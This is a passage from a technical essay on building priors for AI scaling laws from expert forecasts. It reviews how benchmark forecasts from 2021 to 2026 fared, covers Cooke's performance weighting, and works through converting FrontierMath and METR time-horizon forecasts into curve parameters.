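The true curve gives 1.93. The prior from past models almost cancels the evidence of the new runs, because it treats the new method as one more example of the old ones. Widening the prior helps, but an analyst who knows only the past curves cannot tell how much to widen it or which way to move its centre.

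A researcher at the lab may know that the training data or the optimizer has changed, and may have seen how similar changes affected other models. None of this information is in the old curves, and a language model doesn't have it unless someone puts it in the prompt. This is the best argument for asking human experts, but it applies mainly to experts who know specifics of the new design. An expert who knows only the published curves can add little to a prior estimated from them.

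The researcher could also be wrong. If the new method made no difference and the two runs fell on the old curve, the researcher's prior would give an exponent of 0.120 and a forecast of 1.97, while the prior from past models would correctly give 2.00. Whether to prefer the researcher's prior depends on how often experts can tell real improvements from false ones, which can be judged only from their forecasting record.

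## How well experts have forecast benchmark scores

The public record of benchmark forecasts begins in 2021 and comes mostly from paid forecasters, open surveys and mixed panels of specialists. It is relevant to both things a prior needs, a centre close to the truth and a spread of the right width. Forecasters whose spreads are right are called calibrated, which means that over many questions their 80% intervals contain the outcome 80% of the time. Forecasters with accurate medians can still be badly calibrated.

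### Early forecasts were too low

In August 2021, forecasters on the platform Hypermind began predicting the best AI scores on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of subjects from high-school to postgraduate level. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, had commissioned the forecasts, which gave a full probability distribution for June of each of the next four years. By July 2022 the best MATH score was 50.3%, compared with a forecast of 12.7%. The results on both benchmarks were far into the upper tails of the forecast distributions.

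Steinhardt then made personal forecasts for June 2023. The best MATH score, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's distribution, and the best MMLU score, 86.4%, at the 66th. Hypermind's forecasters did reasonably well on MATH this time, but the MMLU result was again far outside their range.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 put similar questions to a group of 169 people. Some were specialists, and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, they had assigned these average probabilities to the results that AI systems went on to achieve:

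| Result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If the four questions were independent, the specialists' forecasts would imply a probability of about 1 in 500 for all four results, and the superforecasters' about 1 in 32,000. But a general speed-up in AI makes all four results more likely, so the specialists may have made one mistake about the overall pace rather than four separate mistakes.

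Across all 38 resolved questions, including questions about climate and weapons, individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that extended the current trend. The group's median was more accurate than a typical individual, but it did not beat the rule either. This is a reason for caution when collecting expert priors, but it may not apply to benchmarks, because many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, where such rules do well.

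The tournament also shows that forecasts with similar medians can differ in their tails. For the best MATH score in 2024, its AI specialists had a median of 80% and a 95th percentile of 95%, while Steinhardt had 80.7% and 97.5%. A 95th percentile should leave a 5% chance of a higher score, but a year later the forecasting site Metaculus put that chance at about 15% for the specialists' figure and 7% for Steinhardt's. Steinhardt attributed the difference mainly to having practised calibration more.

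### The 2025 survey

The most useful evidence on medians and ranges together comes from a survey about 2025. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, report 421 respondents between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Most came through posts on X and the newsletter of AI Digest, which ran the survey. About 73% had some professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less. Respondents forecast the best score on each of five benchmarks by the end of 2025 and could add an 80% interval. The research group Epoch AI published the outcomes:

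| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% of 149 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software engineering) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% of 146 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% of 130 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% of 127 |
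| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% of 132 |

On RE-Bench, 0 is the score of the starting code and 1 is the score of an expert's reference solution.

These medians were good forecasts. Respondents expected large gains on every benchmark, and large gains followed. They clearly overestimated one benchmark and underestimated two. The forecasting group AI Futures Project had a similar result with SWE-bench Verified. Its scenario *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%, according to the group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

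The median forecast for FrontierMath was nearly perfect because two errors offset each other. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best reported score from 2% to 24%. The median forecast was about 30 points too low before the announcement and about 10 points too high after it. Roughly a third of the forecasters on the final leaderboard had answered before the announcement, and pooling them with the rest happened to give a median of 40%. An analyst who recorded only the pooled median would miss that one new result had moved forecasts by about 40 points.

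The large miss on Cybench had several causes. Epoch AI found that some respondents had not extended the trend, and that many expected labs to avoid reporting high scores that might draw attention to dangerous abilities. Their forecasts therefore reflected both what they thought AI could do and what they thought companies would publish. The survey also listed the best score as 35%, because its organisers did not know that a US government institute had measured 45% for OpenAI's o1 model.

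### Were the ranges right?

Across the five benchmarks, 557 of 684 intervals (81%) contained the outcome, close to the 80% expected of calibrated forecasters. But the intervals cover only five outcomes, so they are weaker evidence of calibration than 684 forecasts of separate events would be. On each question, fewer than two in five respondents gave a valid interval, and those who did may have been unusually careful. Epoch AI also raised the OSWorld outcome from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis, so the 81% may be based on the old value.

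Very wide intervals would contain almost any result, so coverage above 80% does not by itself show that the forecasts were good. Respondents could perhaps have given narrower ranges on RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, but their ranges on Cybench were too narrow or too low.

The same people did worse at forecasting the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Their median forecast was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion. Only 57.7% of their 80% intervals contained the outcome. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) argues that calibration on short-term, well-specified questions need not carry over to long-term, vague ones. A lab can test an expert's ranges on next quarter's benchmark scores, but the results may be a poor guide to how reliable that expert's ranges are for a training run a thousand times larger.

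The Forecasting Research Institute's posts on the 2022 tournament and on its later panel do not report how often results fell within forecasters' intervals, so they mainly provide evidence about the accuracy of central estimates.

### How the 2026 forecasts stand

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduces a monthly survey of superforecasters, the public and more than 300 experts, including computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and staff of AI companies. In November and December 2025, the experts forecast the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert forecast was 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

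That is a clear miss, but the benchmark is a noisy measure. A reader of the post pointed out that GPT-5.2's score came from solving five of 15 problems, so each problem is worth 6.7 percentage points. If a model could solve a third of all such problems, its score on a random set of 15 would be between 20% and 47% about five times in six. Before GPT-5.2, the four best models had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems. An analyst who treated the 33% as precise would overestimate how far the experts were from the truth.

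In April and May 2026 the panel forecast AI time horizons. A time horizon is how long humans take to do the tasks that an AI completes at a stated success rate. The evaluation group METR measures time horizons on software tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public for the longest horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026. The longest horizon when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model, which was 18 minutes short of the experts' forecast with more than seven months of the year left.

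Individual forecasters with good records have also guessed too low. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, predicted early in 2026 that the longest horizon at 50% success would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours. A month later Cotra published *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. METR had measured 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February (akimakimov 2026, *AGI Progress Journal*), so the horizon had almost reached Cotra's 20th percentile for December. In June, traders in *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?*, on the play-money market Manifold, gave a 96% chance that METR's horizon would exceed 20 hours during the year. They gave a 99% chance of a score of at least 80% on FrontierMath's first three tiers, twice the score at the end of 2025.

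| Forecast for the end of 2026 | Median | Latest measurement |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), panel experts | 14% | 33%, soon after the survey closed |
| Time horizon at 80% success, panel experts | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours in May 2026 |
| Time horizon at 50% success, Cotra | 24 hours | 14.5 hours in February 2026 |

AI Digest repeated its survey for 2026. The survey closed on 25 January and its questions resolve at the end of December, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. One question asks how long METR's time horizon takes to double. This is a form of structural elicitation because the doubling time describes the slope of a fitted curve, but forecasters see it quoted often enough to have a view. In March, traders on Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, which copies the question, put 53% on a doubling time below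 four months.

Forecasts were too low in 2021, in 2022 and again for 2026, while the 2025 survey was roughly right. Respondents to the 2025 survey expected unusually fast progress in general, and half of them thought machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030. This may explain why their forecasts were more accurate, although respondents who expected this by 2030 forecast the benchmarks no better than those who expected it later. The year 2025 may also have been easier to predict.

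### How wording changes the answer

Some respondents to the 2025 survey forecast RE-Bench scores above the highest possible score, which Epoch AI put at 1.82 by averaging the estimated ceilings of the seven tasks. Based on the written explanations, Epoch AI suspects these respondents had not considered the ceiling. The survey's background material was also unclear about it. It gave estimates of 1.5 to 1.8 for what humans could reach in a week and about 2.0 for the maximum with unlimited time, so respondents could have read it as either allowing or ruling out a forecast of 1.9. The actual winning score, 1.13, came from a test on only five of the seven tasks.

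Impossible forecasts are a problem for an analyst who wants a prior, because a curve with a ceiling of 1.82 cannot produce a score of 2.2. A forecast entry form that shows the ceiling and rejects anything above it would prevent them.

Differences in how scores are measured can cause errors that are harder to notice. When OpenAI announced o3, it reported 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified, and some respondents started from about 72%. Binksmith and colleagues later explained that they did not count this figure because o3 had five attempts at each problem and the question allowed one. Starting from that figure may partly explain why the median forecast was too high. On FrontierMath, the 24% starting score came from OpenAI's tests, but the outcome came from Epoch AI's, where o3 had scored at most 18.7%. Forecasters of MATH scores argued about whether a model that wrote and ran code should count. The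 best score was 69.6% in June 2023, and a model that could run code reached 84.3% within weeks.

The software used to collect forecasts can also distort them. A participant in the Hypermind forecasts recalled that an early version of the site limited how wide a distribution could be. If so, some of the forecasters' apparent overconfidence came from that limit.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI in 2030 and asked its members what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose each one as the closest to reality. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. The Forecasting Research Institute first mistakenly reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, then corrected the report after readers objected.

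Two experts can expect the same share of votes for a scenario but disagree about the probability that most of the panel will choose it. Suppose one expert is sure that a quarter of the panel will choose the rapid scenario, and another sees a 25% chance that everyone will choose it and a 75% chance that nobody will. Both could answer 25%, but the probability of a majority choosing it is zero for the first expert and 25% for the second. An analyst can catch confusion between expected shares and probabilities by asking a few people to explain, in their own words, what would make their answer right or wrong.

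### Weighting experts by their record

Clear wording does not help with experts who are badly calibrated. Roger Cooke's Classical Model, which dates from the late 1980s, gives more weight to experts who do well on seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows or soon will. For each seed question, experts usually state their 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. These divide the possible answers into four ranges, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out the calculation. With N seed questions, the mismatch is

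T = 2N · Σ sₖ·ln(sₖ/pₖ)

where pₖ is the share of true values that should fall in range k and sₖ is the share that did. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a T at least this large, from a χ² distribution with three degrees of freedom.

Suppose two experts each answer ten seed questions about benchmarks, and expert B tends to underestimate progress. The columns count the outcomes in each range:

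| | Below 5% | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above 95% | T | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 2.1 | 0.55 |
| Expert B | 0 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 8.6 | 0.036 |

The analyst multiplies each expert's calibration score by a measure of informativeness, which is higher for narrower distributions, and weights the experts in proportion to the results. If A and B are equally informative, A gets 94% of the weight and B gets 6%. The analyst then averages their distributions using these weights. The full method also removes experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off, chosen to give the combined distribution the best score on the seed questions.

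### Evidence for and against weighting

*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes an early comparison in which performance weights beat equal weights in 44 of 45 studies. But both sets of weights were scored with the same seed questions and formula that had been used to set the performance weights.

In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) set the weights using 80% of the seed questions in each study, scored the combined forecasts on the rest, and repeated this for different splits. Performance weights scored better than equal weights in 42 of 49 studies. They did better because their distributions were narrower, although they were slightly less well calibrated, with an average calibration score of 0.43 against 0.54 for equal weights. The overall score still used Cooke's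 formula, so someone who cares less about narrow distributions might rank the two methods differently.

The team also tested whether experts differ in skill by shuffling answers among the members of each panel, which should change little if good performance is luck. The real panels had more variation between experts than shuffling could plausibly produce. However, Cooke argues in the magazine Resources that forecasting skill does not correlate with citations or status, so an analyst cannot easily find the good forecasters by reputation.

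Averaging the experts' medians, the usual way to combine forecasts, gave a typical error 1.46 times as large as using the median of their averaged distributions, and 1.65 times as large as using performance weights. Most of the improvement therefore came from collecting and combining whole distributions, which an analyst can do even when giving every expert equal weight. Averaging the ends of intervals is particularly bad. If one expert's 90% interval for a benchmark score is 20% to 30% and another's is 60% to 70%, the averaged interval is 40% to 50%, which both experts consider unlikely. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, adds that single-number forecasts occasionally have enormous errors, so averaging more of them may not bring the result closer to a stable value.

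The main objection to weighting experts is that a few seed questions reveal little about them. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) reports an argument by Bolger and Rowe that ten questions are too few, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments. If an overconfident expert's 80% intervals contain only 60% of outcomes in the long run, they will still contain eight or more out of ten about one time in six. A calibrated expert's intervals will contain seven or fewer about one time in three.

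Critics cited by Calleo also object that the calibration score is not a proper scoring rule, so experts can sometimes improve their expected score by stating something other than what they believe. They add that the weights depend on which seed questions the analyst chooses.

Calleo also notes that the calculation assumes the seed questions are independent, but one event can push many answers in the same direction. This problem is especially serious for AI benchmarks. In simulations with 20 strongly related seed questions, 25% of perfectly calibrated experts scored below 0.05, when only 5% should have. With 100 such questions, the figure rose to 68%, because the method counts one shared surprise as many separate errors. In 45 real studies, 75% of the 453 experts scored below 0.05. Many of them were probably overconfident, but some of the low scores may be due to related questions.

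Surprises in benchmark scores are correlated, since a single strong model can set records on several benchmarks in one day. Calleo shows that if the surprises in every pair of questions have a correlation of at least ρ, no number of seed questions can be worth more than 3.7/ρ independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, fifty benchmark questions would be worth at most seven independent ones. An analyst could do better by spreading the seed questions over several years of model releases, or by mixing benchmark scores with unpublished results from small training runs, so that the surprises have more varied causes.

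Imperfect weights can still be useful. Calleo simulated panels of eight experts, of whom two or four were badly calibrated, and scored the combined forecasts on new questions. Without a cut-off, performance-weighted forecasts had errors 13% to 19% lower than equally weighted ones. With the cut-off, nearly all the weight went to one or two experts, and most of the gain disappeared. Correcting the scores for related questions made them fairer to calibrated experts but did not improve the combined forecasts.

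For a scaling-law prior, moderate weights without a cut-off therefore seem sensible when the analyst has ten or more reasonably varied seed questions. With only the five benchmarks of the 2025 survey, equal weights are safer. The analyst can still check the direction of the misses. If outcomes keep landing above the panel's medians, its forecasts need higher medians or wider upper tails, regardless of which member scored best.

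## Turning a benchmark forecast into curve parameters

Even a well-calibrated panel gives only a score and a date, whereas a scaling law relates results to compute. To convert the forecast into curve parameters, the analyst has to assume how the score depends on compute and how much compute the future model will use. These assumptions can change the fitted parameters more than disagreements between experts do.

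### From compute to score

One route goes through the loss. The law L(C) = E + A·C^(−a) gives a model's loss, and a second curve, usually logistic, converts the loss into a score:

S(L) = g + (c − g) / (1 + e^(κ(L − L*)))

Here g is the score from guessing, c is the ceiling, L* is the loss at which the climb is half done, and κ is the steepness. The direct route leaves out the loss and adds a ceiling to the benchmark curve introduced earlier:

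S(C) = g + (c − g) / (1 + e^(−k(log₁₀C − m)))

| Parameter of the direct curve | What to ask an expert | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Floor, g | Usually nothing | The number of options per question, or the scores of tiny models |
| Ceiling, c | What share of the questions have a correct, gradable answer? | Audits of the answer key |
| Midpoint, m | How much compute would bring the score halfway up? | Scores of existing models near the middle |
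| Slope, k | What would the score be at two amounts of compute, both well away from the floor and the ceiling? | Past scores at known compute |

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that respondents to the 2025 survey expected fast gains on SWE-bench Verified because scores had reached the "steep part of the s-curve", and that they put the ceiling at around 90%. The slope implied by a forecast depends heavily on the ceiling. With a ceiling of 100%, going from 55% to the median forecast of 88% raises the log-odds, ln(S/(c − S)), by 1.8. With a ceiling of 90%, the rise is 3.3, so the same forecast implies a slope nearly twice as steep.

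Over a short range the two routes agree. A tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 2.3·a·(L − E), which gives

k ≈ 2.3·κ·a·(L − E)

A score forecast can therefore determine the product of κ, the exponent and the reducible loss, but none of them separately. An analyst who wants a prior on the exponent needs the other two from another source. The product also shrinks as compute grows. With an exponent of 0.178, a hundredfold increase in compute leaves 44% of the reducible loss, so k should fall to 44% of its earlier value. The direct curve keeps k constant, so it predicts higher scores for large runs than a chain with the same slope today.

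### The FrontierMath forecast

FrontierMath has no multiple-choice options, so g is close to zero, and for simplicity the ceiling here is 100%. The slope is then the change in log-odds divided by the number of tenfold increases in compute. The survey's median forecast was 40%, and the best score after OpenAI announced o3 was 24%:

ln(0.40/0.60) − ln(0.24/0.76) = −0.41 + 1.15 = 0.75

The survey did not ask how much compute the winning model would use, so the analyst has to assume a growth rate. If compute grows 5-fold in the year, the slope is 0.75/log₁₀5, or 1.07. If it grows 15-fold, the slope is 0.64. The 15-fold figure could describe effective compute, for example if raw compute grew 5-fold and better algorithms made each operation three times as effective.

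The starting score matters even more. The survey originally listed 2%, and with that score and 5-fold growth, the same forecast implies a slope of 5.0. At that slope, a model needs about 8 times more compute to go from 10% to 90%, compared with about 13,000 times more at a slope of 1.07.

Neither calculation describes what a typical respondent believed, because the pooled 40% hides medians of roughly 10% before the o3 announcement and 50% after it. Pairing each group with the score it had seen gives much closer results:

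| Starting score | Forecast | Rise in log-odds | Slope, 5-fold growth | Slope, 15-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 40%, everyone | 0.75 | 1.07 | 0.64 |
| 2% | 40%, everyone | 3.49 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| 2% | about 10%, before o3 | 1.69 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| 24% | about 50%, after o3 | 1.15 | 1.6 | 1.0 |

So most of the apparent uncertainty about the slope, from 1.07 to 5.0, comes from mismatched answers. An analyst should record the score each respondent had in mind and convert the answers one at a time. Even then, starting scores near zero need extra care. If the true starting score had been 1% instead of 2%, the slope would have been 6.0 instead of 5.0, and at 3% it would have been 4.4.

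The assumed growth rate of compute doesn't affect the forecast dates. With the 24% start and the 40% forecast, the curve reaches 50% in July 2026 and 58% by the end of that year under either growth rate. The growth rate does affect the predicted score for a run of known size, because the curve's midpoint is 12 times the starting compute under one rate and 65 times under the other. In June 2026, prediction-market traders thought a score of at least 80% by December was almost certain. That is far above the curve's 58% and a little above the 76% implied by the forecasts of the group that had seen o3.

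To get a full prior, the analyst repeats the conversion for each respondent's quantiles and also draws compute growth from a distribution. The forecast score and compute growth should not be drawn independently, because someone who forecasts a high score may be expecting a huge training run, and so a large growth rate, rather than a steep slope. The analyst cannot tell from the survey's answers whether a respondent expects this or a steep slope with less compute growth.

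### The time-horizon forecast

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* fits a logistic curve to an AI agent's successes and failures against the time each task takes a human expert. The agent's horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%. Horizons have no upper limit, so analysts usually fit a straight line to their logarithm over time, and the slope gives the doubling time.

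The median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel expected the 80% horizon to grow from 1.5 hours, when the survey opened on 20 April 2026, to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, 8.4 months later. That is log₂(3.4/1.5), or 1.18, doublings, so the doubling time is 8.4/1.18, or about seven months. There is a precedent for this conversion in a Manifold market, *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?*, which listed the doubling time that each answer implied, such as seven months for a horizon of 8 hours.

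The panel also forecast when the 80% horizon would reach 8 hours, and the Forecasting Research Institute reports medians of 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. That is 2.4 doublings from 1.5 hours, which provides a second estimate:

| Group | Forecast for end of 2026 | Implied doubling time | Median year for 8 hours | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 7.1 months | 2030 | 18 to 23 months |
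| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 6.9 months | 2028 | 8 to 13 months |
| Public | 3 hours | 8.4 months | 2037 | 53 to 58 months |

A prior centred on a single constant doubling time cannot reproduce both of the experts' medians. The experts may have expected a sharp slowdown after 2026, or they may not have compared their two answers. The analyst should show them the conflict and ask which explanation is right, because an expected slowdown requires a different curve, whereas an oversight only requires them to correct their answers.

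An outdated starting value distorts the result as much here as on FrontierMath. Anyone who knew of METR's 3.1-hour measurement in May and still answered 3.4 hours would have been predicting a doubling time of almost five years. The start date may also be too late. If the 1.5-hour model had come out two months before the survey opened, the forecast would imply a doubling time of 8.8 months.

A doubling time describes progress per month, so converting it into a scaling law again requires the assumption about compute growth. Doubling every 7.1 months means growing 3.2-fold a year. If the horizon is proportional to a power of compute, that power is 0.73 if compute grows 5-fold a year and 0.43 if it grows 15-fold.

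METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Forecasts in that range are partly about the tasks METR will have built by the time the forecasts resolve.

### What "best score by December" leaves open

The best benchmark score on a given date depends on how much the leading lab spends, how efficient its algorithms are, how it trains the model after pretraining, how much compute the model uses to answer, and who tests and reports the result. A scaling law accounts only for spending, or for spending and algorithmic efficiency if its input is effective compute.

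Respondents' explanations in 2025 show that the other causes affected their forecasts. According to Epoch AI, some expected high scores on SWE-bench Verified because labs train specifically for it, and others because its tasks suit reasoning models. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest recorded score on RE-Bench, but nobody had tested Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2, either of which might have scored higher.

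Even the amount of compute is hard to estimate. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that people often overestimate the compute behind the company's models, and that most of the Claude models released that year each used less than 10^26 operations. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that these included models that advanced the frontier. If the compute behind the best FrontierMath model had only doubled in 2025, the slope would have been 2.5 instead of 1.07. Measuring the input as effective compute, which includes algorithmic gains, avoids implausibly steep slopes, but analysts often estimate those gains from the same kinds of results they want to predict, which can make the argument circular.

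Compute used at test time can be worth as much as a bigger training run. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, fitted a formula for coding tests in which a model passes if any of n attempts works:

log(−log Q) = p + q·log C + r·log n + s·log C·log n

Q is the pass rate, and the last term lets extra attempts help larger models more. Suppose allowing ten attempts instead of one cuts −log Q by 37%. A model that passes 30% of problems with one attempt would then pass 47% with ten. Two experts who agree about the model could therefore give forecasts 17 percentage points apart if one assumes a single attempt and the other assumes ten.

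A conditional question fixes these things in advance. For example:

*Suppose a lab trains a model with 10^26 operations, using only methods published by the end of 2024. Epoch AI tests it with one attempt per problem and a limit of 100,000 tokens per attempt. What percentage of FrontierMath problems will it solve?*

An analyst can find the slope by asking an expert for the score at two amounts of compute, without needing a starting score or a growth rate. If the expert says 32% for one amount and 48% for three times as much, the log-odds rise by 0.67, so the slope is 0.67/log₁₀3, or 1.4. The analyst can also check these answers against the expert's forecast when compute isn't specified. If the expert thinks the two amounts are equally likely, that forecast should average 40%.

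The question has to be worded so that experts don't treat the size of a training run as evidence about the lab's methods. A lab is more likely to pay for a huge run when its smaller runs have gone well, so learning that a lab has trained with 10^27 operations is evidence that its methods are good. An expert who reasons this way will give a slope that is too steep. Telling the expert that the lab decided the budget before testing the method, or that the recipe is identical at both scales, prevents this inference.

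Conditional questions are harder to answer and to score. People outside the labs rarely know how much compute a model used, so they can't use the results they remember. The model described may never be trained, in which case the question can't be scored. The 2025 survey's encouraging record comes from questions about the best score by a date, so it is little evidence of how well the same people would answer conditional ones.

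The trade seems worthwhile for lab staff, because they know how much compute their own runs used and can sometimes train a small model to settle a question. For public forecasters, it would be better to keep the ordinary question, ask separately about the winning model's compute, and treat the resulting slope as a rough estimate. Open scaling ladders could supply some conditional questions that resolve, since every model follows the same published recipe.

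### Do scores follow a curve at all?

The conversions also assume that a smooth curve links scores to scale. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that the score was close to linear in a simple transformation of the loss on only 18 (39%). On the other 28, scores fell with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, scattered widely or showed no trend.

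Small changes in the set-up could alter the result. Models trained on one text collection seemed to learn a question-answering task faster than models trained on another when Lourie and colleagues measured the loss on web text, but the order reversed when they measured it on computer code. CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, had a clean trend in one group's experiments and an irregular one in another's.

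Krajewski and colleagues, at Apple, are more optimistic. They trained models with up to 17 billion weights in 130 experiments and fitted

−log Q = A/C^α

to twelve popular benchmarks, where Q is the accuracy after subtracting the part due to guessing. They fitted the curve on runs of up to 6 × 10^21 operations and predicted runs up to 6.7 times larger. The average error was 2.0 percentage points. The worst case was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, at 5.6 points. Predicting scores directly from compute also beat predicting the loss first, because the errors of the two steps add up.

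The two results conflict less than they seem to. A score that stays flat and then climbs steeply counts as irregular under a linear test, but an S-curve can describe it, so the 39% understates how often S-curves would work. S-curves still can't fit the tasks on which larger models do worse. Krajewski and colleagues also had an easier problem, because they kept the recipe fixed, extrapolated less than tenfold, and fitted the curve without runs that scored within 5 points of guessing.

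Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, tested the step from loss to score separately. They gave a logistic curve the true loss at every later stage of training, so all of its error came from that step. Its predictions were off by 3.6 percentage points on average over 66 tasks, and its error was about four times larger on unfamiliar model families than on new runs of familiar ones. A neural network given individual token losses and the scores from the first fifth of each run was off by 2.0 points. Even a version given only the early scores beat the logistic curve in nine of ten groups of tasks. A recent score from the same model family therefore gives an analyst information that a perfect loss forecast would not.

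Scores near zero are the hardest to extrapolate, and they are common on new benchmarks. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, dealt with this by making the problems easier. They showed models part of a worked solution, or let a stronger model influence each word of the answer, and varied the amount of help H. Small models that scored almost nothing unaided then produced a usable trend. The curve they fitted is the direct S-curve with help added to log compute, plus a flat minimum F:

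S = max(F, g + (c − g)·σ(β₁·log₁₀C + β₂·H + β₃))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Fitted to models trained with at most 10^20 operations, it predicted the GSM8K score of a model trained with 10^23 operations, 25.9%, to within 3 points. An ordinary curve missed by 13. Across several model families and benchmarks the median error was 4.3 points, compared with 21.

That is a strong result for a difficult extrapolation. However, the main comparisons used only cases where some models scored zero and others did not, which is where hints should help most. The method needs worked solutions or a stronger model. Labs usually have solutions to their own benchmarks, so a lab could use hinted scores to narrow its prior on the midpoint before asking any experts. Experts would probably struggle to forecast hinted scores, since few people have seen any.

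Even among smooth curves, the choice of formula affects predictions far from the data. For FrontierMath, with the 24% start, the 40% forecast and 5-fold growth, the Apple formula gives 56% after a second year, close to the logistic curve's 58%. But it predicts that reaching 90% will take about ten times more compute than the logistic curve does. A forecast for next December cannot show which formula is right, so the analyst should either ask forecasters about a much larger run or divide the prior between the two formulas.

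### Exponential trends and S-shaped trends

Time horizons require a similar choice of curve. METR fitted an exponential, which never flattens. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to the same 15 leading models and found that the fastest growth had already passed, in June 2025. The S-curve's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for the exponential. This comparison is biased towards the S-curve because Ge and colleagues minimised errors in the horizon itself, which gives the longest horizons the most weight, while METR minimised errors in the horizon's logarithm.

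New measurements quickly exceeded the ceiling implied by the S-curve. A symmetrical S-curve is at half its ceiling when growth is fastest. The longest 50% horizon in August 2025 was 2 hours 17 minutes, so a curve whose growth peaked in June 2025 would level off at about four or five hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had reached about five hours by January 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 14.5 hours in February, the month the S-curve paper appeared.

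Ge and colleagues also modelled the horizon as a product of two S-curves, one for the base model and one for reasoning. They proved that a product of many staggered S-curves keeps growing rapidly until the last one flattens. A long exponential trend may therefore consist of successive methods that each level off. This means that an expert who expects today's method to level off and one who expects the record to keep doubling can both be right. We can tell which of the two an expert is forecasting only if the question names the method.

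### Pooled capability indices

A single benchmark is informative only while scores are well away from its floor and ceiling. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 benchmarks into one scale using 1,324 scores from 179 models. The score of model i on benchmark j is

S = σ(αⱼ(Cᵢ − Dⱼ))

where Cᵢ is the model's capability (not compute), Dⱼ is the benchmark's difficulty and αⱼ its slope. Adding a constant to every capability and difficulty changes nothing, and neither does doubling them all and halving the slopes. To make the parameters identifiable, the team gave one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

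On this scale GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65, and the best models gained 0.55 units a year. Capability also predicts METR's horizons fairly well, with an R² of 0.85:

horizon = exp(3.69·C − 4.58)

With this formula, 0.55 units a year corresponds to a doubling time of about four months. If 50% and 80% horizons grow at the same rate, the panel's forecast of a seven-month doubling time corresponds to 0.32 units a year, which implies that progress would slow by about 40%. However, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that its version of the index had grown almost twice as fast in the latest two years as in the two before.

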